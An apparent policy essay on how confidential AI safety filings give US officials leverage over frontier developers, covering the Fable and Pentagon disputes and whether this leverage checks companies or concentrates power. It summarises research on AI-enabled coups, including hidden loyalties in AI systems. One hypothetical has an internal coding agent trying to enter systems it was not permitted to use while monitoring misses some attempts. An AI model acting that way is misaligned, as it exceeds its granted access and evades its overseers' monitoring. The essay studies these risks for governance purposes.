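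In August, five senators made a related argument in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They warned that customers who can't predict when the government might restrict an American model will plan around that risk, perhaps by choosing a Chinese one. They said the share price of a Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the Fable order. Share prices rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

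The largest developers may have little reason to object to secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the coalition's view that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules. A company that has read the rules can design its next model and launch schedule around them. It could lose this advantage if it annoys the officials who decide which companies take part.

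Some secrecy is justified. If the test questions were public, a developer could escape review by training a model to fail them. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to find which organisations had access to the most powerful models. The coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the government may need to withhold some details, but asks for the framework's standards, requirements and structure to be made public. The risks of cheating and hacking don't explain why the public can't read a description of the government's legal authority or find out whether a company can appeal.

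### Partial remedies

Governments could publish less than every report and still remove some of the leverage. The figures here again come from the invented example.

| Remedy | $50m leak threat | $300m enforcement threat | Officials' claims about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish reports after a delay | Falls to about $30m, then to nothing | Weakens later if rivals' records show unequal treatment | The company can check some of them after the delay |
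| Publish combined totals | No change | Weakens slightly if many breaches went unpunished | The company can check only claims about totals |
| Securities filings | Ends for facts important to investors | No change, or grows if the filing adds evidence | Little change |
| Publish government demands and decisions | No change | Weakens if officials are singling a company out | The company can check what officials asked of rivals |

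Delaying publication gives developers time to repair a fault before attackers read about it. It also weakens the threat of a leak, because the company knows the report will come out anyway. Suppose publication after a year, when the company has replaced the faulty model, would cost it $80 million, and an immediate leak would cost $200 million. If the chance of a leak is 25%, the threat is worth $30 million to the government (25% of the $120 million difference) instead of $50 million. But a delay doesn't help a company that has to answer a demand this week, and the Fable dispute took less than three weeks.

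Combined totals protect companies' identities but are useful only if the government counts the right things. In the example of the late reports, an annual summary might show that four of 20 reports had arrived late. The fined developer would learn that three other late reports had gone unpunished and could ask a court to find out why. A summary that gave only the number of incidents would not help the developer. But because there are so few frontier developers, a detailed table might reveal which company was which.

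A securities rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Materiality depends on money rather than public danger, so a failure that caused a $200 million loss could be material at a young AI company, while the same failure and loss could be trivial at Google's parent, Alphabet. The rule also concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it may not have covered OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had been listed.

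Publicly traded American companies have also long had to disclose major legal proceedings, including those they know a government agency is contemplating. This could expose a serious threat to sue, but not a quiet request to delay a launch, which isn't a legal proceeding. The 2023 rule also created a small new source of leverage by letting the US Attorney General postpone a company's disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety. An official could offer a delay as a favour or refuse one as a punishment.

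Publishing the government's demands would address pressure on companies more directly than publishing the companies' safety information. It would show whether officials had asked for something unrelated to safety and whether they had asked rivals for the same thing. Companies wouldn't have to publish dangerous details, so they would have less reason to write less detailed reports. Lawyers could examine the basis of the Fable order closely because Bloomberg obtained and published the private letter.

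The five senators asked for a version of this. They wanted to know what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, formally or informally, to change a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls if the developer refuses. They also asked how the administration records such demands under federal records law, which matters because officials can avoid a rule that covers only letters by phoning instead. A stronger rule would let a company ignore any demand not made in writing, except for a short period in an emergency.

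Publishing a demand can hurt a company, just as a drug regulator's public warning may scare off buyers before anyone has proved a violation. But companies shouldn't be able to veto publication, because a company that has made a quiet deal may want to hide it as much as the officials do. Delaying publication for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, would give both sides time to resolve an urgent problem. Officials could move classified details to an annex for the congressional intelligence committees and publish the rest.

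Decisions about trusted partners could follow the same approach. The national cyber director's office could publish how many of each developer's customers it had approved and refused, without naming the customers. If it had refused half of one developer's customers and none of another's, the first developer would have a reason to demand an explanation.

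## Does this leverage check AI companies or concentrate power further?

Publishing officials' demands would let outsiders see what the government asks of AI companies, but people would still disagree about whether officials should have this leverage. Some see it as a necessary check on a handful of companies that control a dangerous technology. Critics reply that it could give a president control of the same technology without a vote in Congress. Others fear that a government and a company it favours will trade information for protection, and both will grow stronger at everyone else's expense.

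### The case for leverage as a check

Supporters of public oversight point out that nobody elected the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes the United States as a republic whose people have given the state an effective monopoly on violence, and where only the democratic process decides how that power is used. A company with a model that can break into computer networks has some comparable power, but voters can't remove its chief executive.

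Companies also know far more about their models than officials do. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. She accepts that Anthropic was trying to be responsible when it held back Mythos, but she objects that public safety then depended on a few executives, and that a different chief executive might have chosen differently.

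Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally, because those models have no public launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company could use such models to build up great economic power unnoticed, and that its leaders could use that power against an elected government. A government could also lose power without anyone intending it, by coming to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. Confidential filings on internal use may be one of the few ways a government can learn of these risks in advance.

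In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should prepare before they are sure they need to. As AI hardware spreads, algorithms improve and companies release more dangerous models, governments may lose any ability to restrain AI development. People may not recognise the point of no return when it comes, so he recommends acting cautiously now, which would sacrifice relatively little.

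A regulator also needs a way to make companies act on what it learns. California's fines are too small to do that, so supporters can reasonably argue that officials need to be able to apply more pressure when a filing reveals a serious danger.

This is a good argument for pressure to reduce the danger described in the filing, but a much weaker one for private bargaining, because a legislature that wanted stronger pressure could pass a law with larger fines and a power to delay releases.

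### The case that it strengthens the executive

The most developed warning about concentrated power is Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but the paper argues that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the military later uses. A small group in government or at an AI company could have exclusive access to exceptional abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy.

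If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people can refuse an unlawful order. A developer that limits how the government may use its model takes over part of their role in refusing such orders. A president who could use safety filings to remove those limits would face one fewer obstacle to having unlawful orders carried out, and would not have to ask Congress. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a related case in which a government trains military AI to obey a particular leader instead of the law.

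Critics of the Trump administration saw signs of this kind of control in 2026. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Anthropic had every reason on paper to think it could release Fable. The president's order had ruled out mandatory licensing, and David Sacks had praised OpenAI for making a model of similar ability widely available. But Ball thinks the deciding factor in practice was that Anthropic was a political enemy of the administration, partly by its own choice. He concludes that every frontier developer now needs an "explicit green light" from the government.

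ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* goes further, arguing that when national security is at stake, the US government uses purchasing and security designations to get what the Chinese government gets through law and ownership. This overstates the similarity, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, sued, won in one of two courts, and still sells Claude to the public.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* suggests repealing the supply-chain law because officials had shown they couldn't use it responsibly. Repeal would also remove a tool against suppliers controlled by hostile states. Congress could instead require proof of malice, which the dissenting judge in Anthropic's appeal thought the law already required.

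A government can have bargaining power over a company without being close to a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. The secrecy of the filings helps explain why corrections would fail, since courts and voters can't correct a demand they never hear about. It doesn't explain why a president who wins a contract term would go on to seize power.

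In their research on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that company leaders, as well as heads of state, could seize power, and they recommend more government oversight of AI projects. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that more oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### The case that they may help each other

A government and an AI company could both gain control while the public loses it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can gain control at the expense of its people, and that several parties can lose control at once.

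80,000 Hours describes how this might happen in an invented scenario. The US government puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. A company called Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails. The officials who are supposed to supervise Apex depend on it for the information they need to do so. The scenario shows how an exchange of information for influence could go wrong without a threat from either side, though it isn't evidence that this will happen.

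Some critics think the government and the industry are already close. Brian J. Chen of the nonprofit Data & Society, quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience*, argues that the federal government uses its regulatory, diplomatic and financial powers "to organize the US AI industry". Hatheway objected to a White House plan for intelligence agencies to review models under rules written with the companies. She thought this would be no better than relying on the executives.

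The companies' calls for oversight may also protect them. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the agency (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). They planned to set the terms of their audits and choose the auditors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they could use safety to shut out smaller competitors. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years. It could sincerely want regulation that also helps its business.

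Confidential filings could make such a partnership more valuable. In the earlier invented example, a firm would concede up to $350 million to avoid an enforcement action and a leak. Suppose a rival has admitted the same fault in its own filing, and officials offer to pursue the rival instead. If the officials won, the firm would gain customers worth $300 million. With the same 60% chance of winning, the offer is worth $180 million, so the firm would now concede up to $530 million.

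Without the two filings, the government would have only a 10% chance against either company, and the firm would concede at most $80 million. The government's informational leverage has therefore risen from $300 million to $450 million, because officials can offer the firm a reward as well as threaten it. The reward harms the rival, and the public remains exposed to a fault that officials have agreed to ignore.

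Nobody has shown that officials have made such a trade with an AI company. In June the government held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be odd if it were protecting them. But the largest developers saw a draft of testing rules that the public still can't read, and OpenAI has offered the government a stake, so each side has something the other may want.

### Where the three views part

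The executive branch is currently much stronger than the AI companies. It took two of Anthropic's models offline in an evening, and no AI company could do anything similar to a federal department. People who fear the companies more are mostly thinking about the future. In 80,000 Hours' scenario, AI companies produce most federal tax revenue by 2032, so the government would find it very hard to defy them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 percent of the language-model services businesses bought through APIs, which suggests a government would have few suppliers to choose from.

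Rapid progress in AI wouldn't settle the argument, because it would increase the danger from both a company that escaped control and a president who controlled the companies.

Supporters of oversight rely on voters to remove a government that abuses its power. Voters can do this only if they learn of the abuse, and elections are too slow for a dispute like the one over Fable.

Courts have given mixed answers on whether the government can treat a supplier's contractual safety limit as a national security threat. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* described the question as unresolved. The D.C. Circuit has since said that the government can do so under one statute, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

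People outside the company have even less chance. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms into removing posts. They lost for lack of standing, partly because they couldn't prove that government pressure had directly caused the removal of their posts, as Platformer explains. The counterfactual test requires much the same proof. If a developer quietly dropped a limit on surveillance, the people under surveillance would have to show that the developer would have kept it without government pressure, and the evidence would be in a confidential filing.

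Anthropic kept its two contract limits despite the Pentagon's threats, and some customers seem to have rewarded it. The newsletter AI Central reports that Anthropic's free users had risen by 60 percent since January and that its paid subscribers had more than doubled. But the Pentagon found another supplier for its classified networks within hours. A company's refusal on principle won't protect the public if a rival accepts the same work.

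A company that gives in may also lose its influence over later decisions. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that AI companies' ability to negotiate with the government was one of the main ways AI might turn out well, even after nationalization, and that the Fable order made this less likely. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2026) that pressure from the Pentagon could also make companies more cautious about working with the government, since a wrong step could bring partial nationalization or ruin.

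**Whether demands serve safety or loyalty.** Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) presents the dispute as an attempt to make technology companies "fall in line". The Pentagon's defenders saw a supplier trying to decide how an elected government could lawfully use its tools. Wiblin (2026) argues that people can favour AI regulation without accepting the Pentagon's methods. He points out that the Pentagon could have ended the contract, and that its designation could set a precedent for dictating how private companies operate.

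### Two demands

Suppose a developer tells a safety agency that its monitoring missed one in five attempts by an internal coding agent to enter systems it wasn't allowed to use. Officials then demand either that the developer delay its next model until the monitoring works, or that it let an intelligence agency use its current model to analyse Americans' location data in bulk. The developer's contract forbids this surveillance, but no law clearly does.

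| View | Delay the model until the monitoring works | Allow the surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage is a needed check | Supports it, because the public can't protect itself from a danger it can't see | Divided: elected officials should decide lawful uses, but the filing says nothing about surveillance |
| Leverage strengthens the executive | Accepts it if officials have legal authority and the delay has a clear end | Opposes it, because it removes a limit on the executive itself |
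| Government and company may collude | Asks whether favoured rivals with the same fault also have to wait | Expects a trade in which officials stop asking about the monitoring |

All three groups could accept the delay under the right conditions, but they would still have to agree on what counts as a working safeguard. During the Fable dispute, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. A delay that lasted until that standard was met might never end.

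Even supporters of oversight disagree about the surveillance demand. The best argument for it is that a private company shouldn't set surveillance policy for a democracy. Ball draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield to separate democratic questions, such as how much risk or unfairness a society will accept, from technical questions, such as how serious a jailbreak is. By that division, limits on surveillance are a democratic question, and neither the company nor an official who holds damaging information about it has a special right to answer it. Congress could debate the surveillance openly and set limits, whereas a private concession leaves the decision to two parties who may both want to hide it.

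The developer can also meet one demand to escape the other. Suppose the delay would cost it $90 million, while dropping the surveillance limit would cost it $40 million in lost customers and staff. The developer saves $50 million if officials accept the surveillance work instead of the delay. Officials who had wanted the surveillance from the start would also be happy. The public would then have neither a working monitor nor a limit on surveillance, even though the government's original warning of danger was accurate.

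### When the same filing supports a check

The developer's report helps the government check the developer if the person who judges the repair gains nothing from any other concession the developer makes. Technical staff could set a target, such as monitoring that catches 95 percent of attempts, and apply it to every developer with the same fault. The delay would end when the developer met the target. Ball thought political officials were poorly placed to judge Fable's jailbreak because they had little time or technical background and were already prejudiced against Anthropic.

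Officials should also have to give reasons for their decisions, and someone else should be able to overrule them. Ball contrasts the Fable order with the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals. The agency can refuse to approve a drug only on grounds set by law. It must explain the problem in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball doesn't want a copy of the agency for AI, but these three requirements would help officials defend a demand for a repair, while making it much harder for them to attach a demand for surveillance to the same filing. An appeal would have to be decided within days to help in a dispute like the one over Fable.

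The filing should reach more than one part of the government. If only the executive has it, officials can agree to overlook the faulty monitoring without anyone noticing. If a congressional committee and an independent auditor also have it, they can ask why the company sold the model without fixing the monitoring. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends sharing powerful AI capabilities with several trusted bodies when it isn't safe to share them widely. Wider sharing raises the risk of leaks, and it protects against such an agreement only if the committee isn't controlled by people who want the same deal.

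Independent experts need their own means of checking what companies and officials claim. Hatheway proposes a network of university and nonprofit laboratories with stable funding and computing power that doesn't come from the companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for rebalancing power between states, companies, people and AI systems, recommends independent oversight bodies that can compel evidence, and publicly owned AI, so that neither governments nor citizens depend entirely on the companies. Public AI would weaken a dominant supplier, but it would also give an abusive executive branch a model with no outside developer to refuse its orders. It would therefore need outside checks too.

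Without these conditions, officials may not even have to mention surveillance. An official who alone decides when the monitoring is good enough can keep asking for more tests. The developer knows which contract limit the official dislikes and how much each week of delay costs. If it offers to drop the limit and the official approves the model the next day, the government's records will show only a delay for a safety repair and a voluntary contract change.
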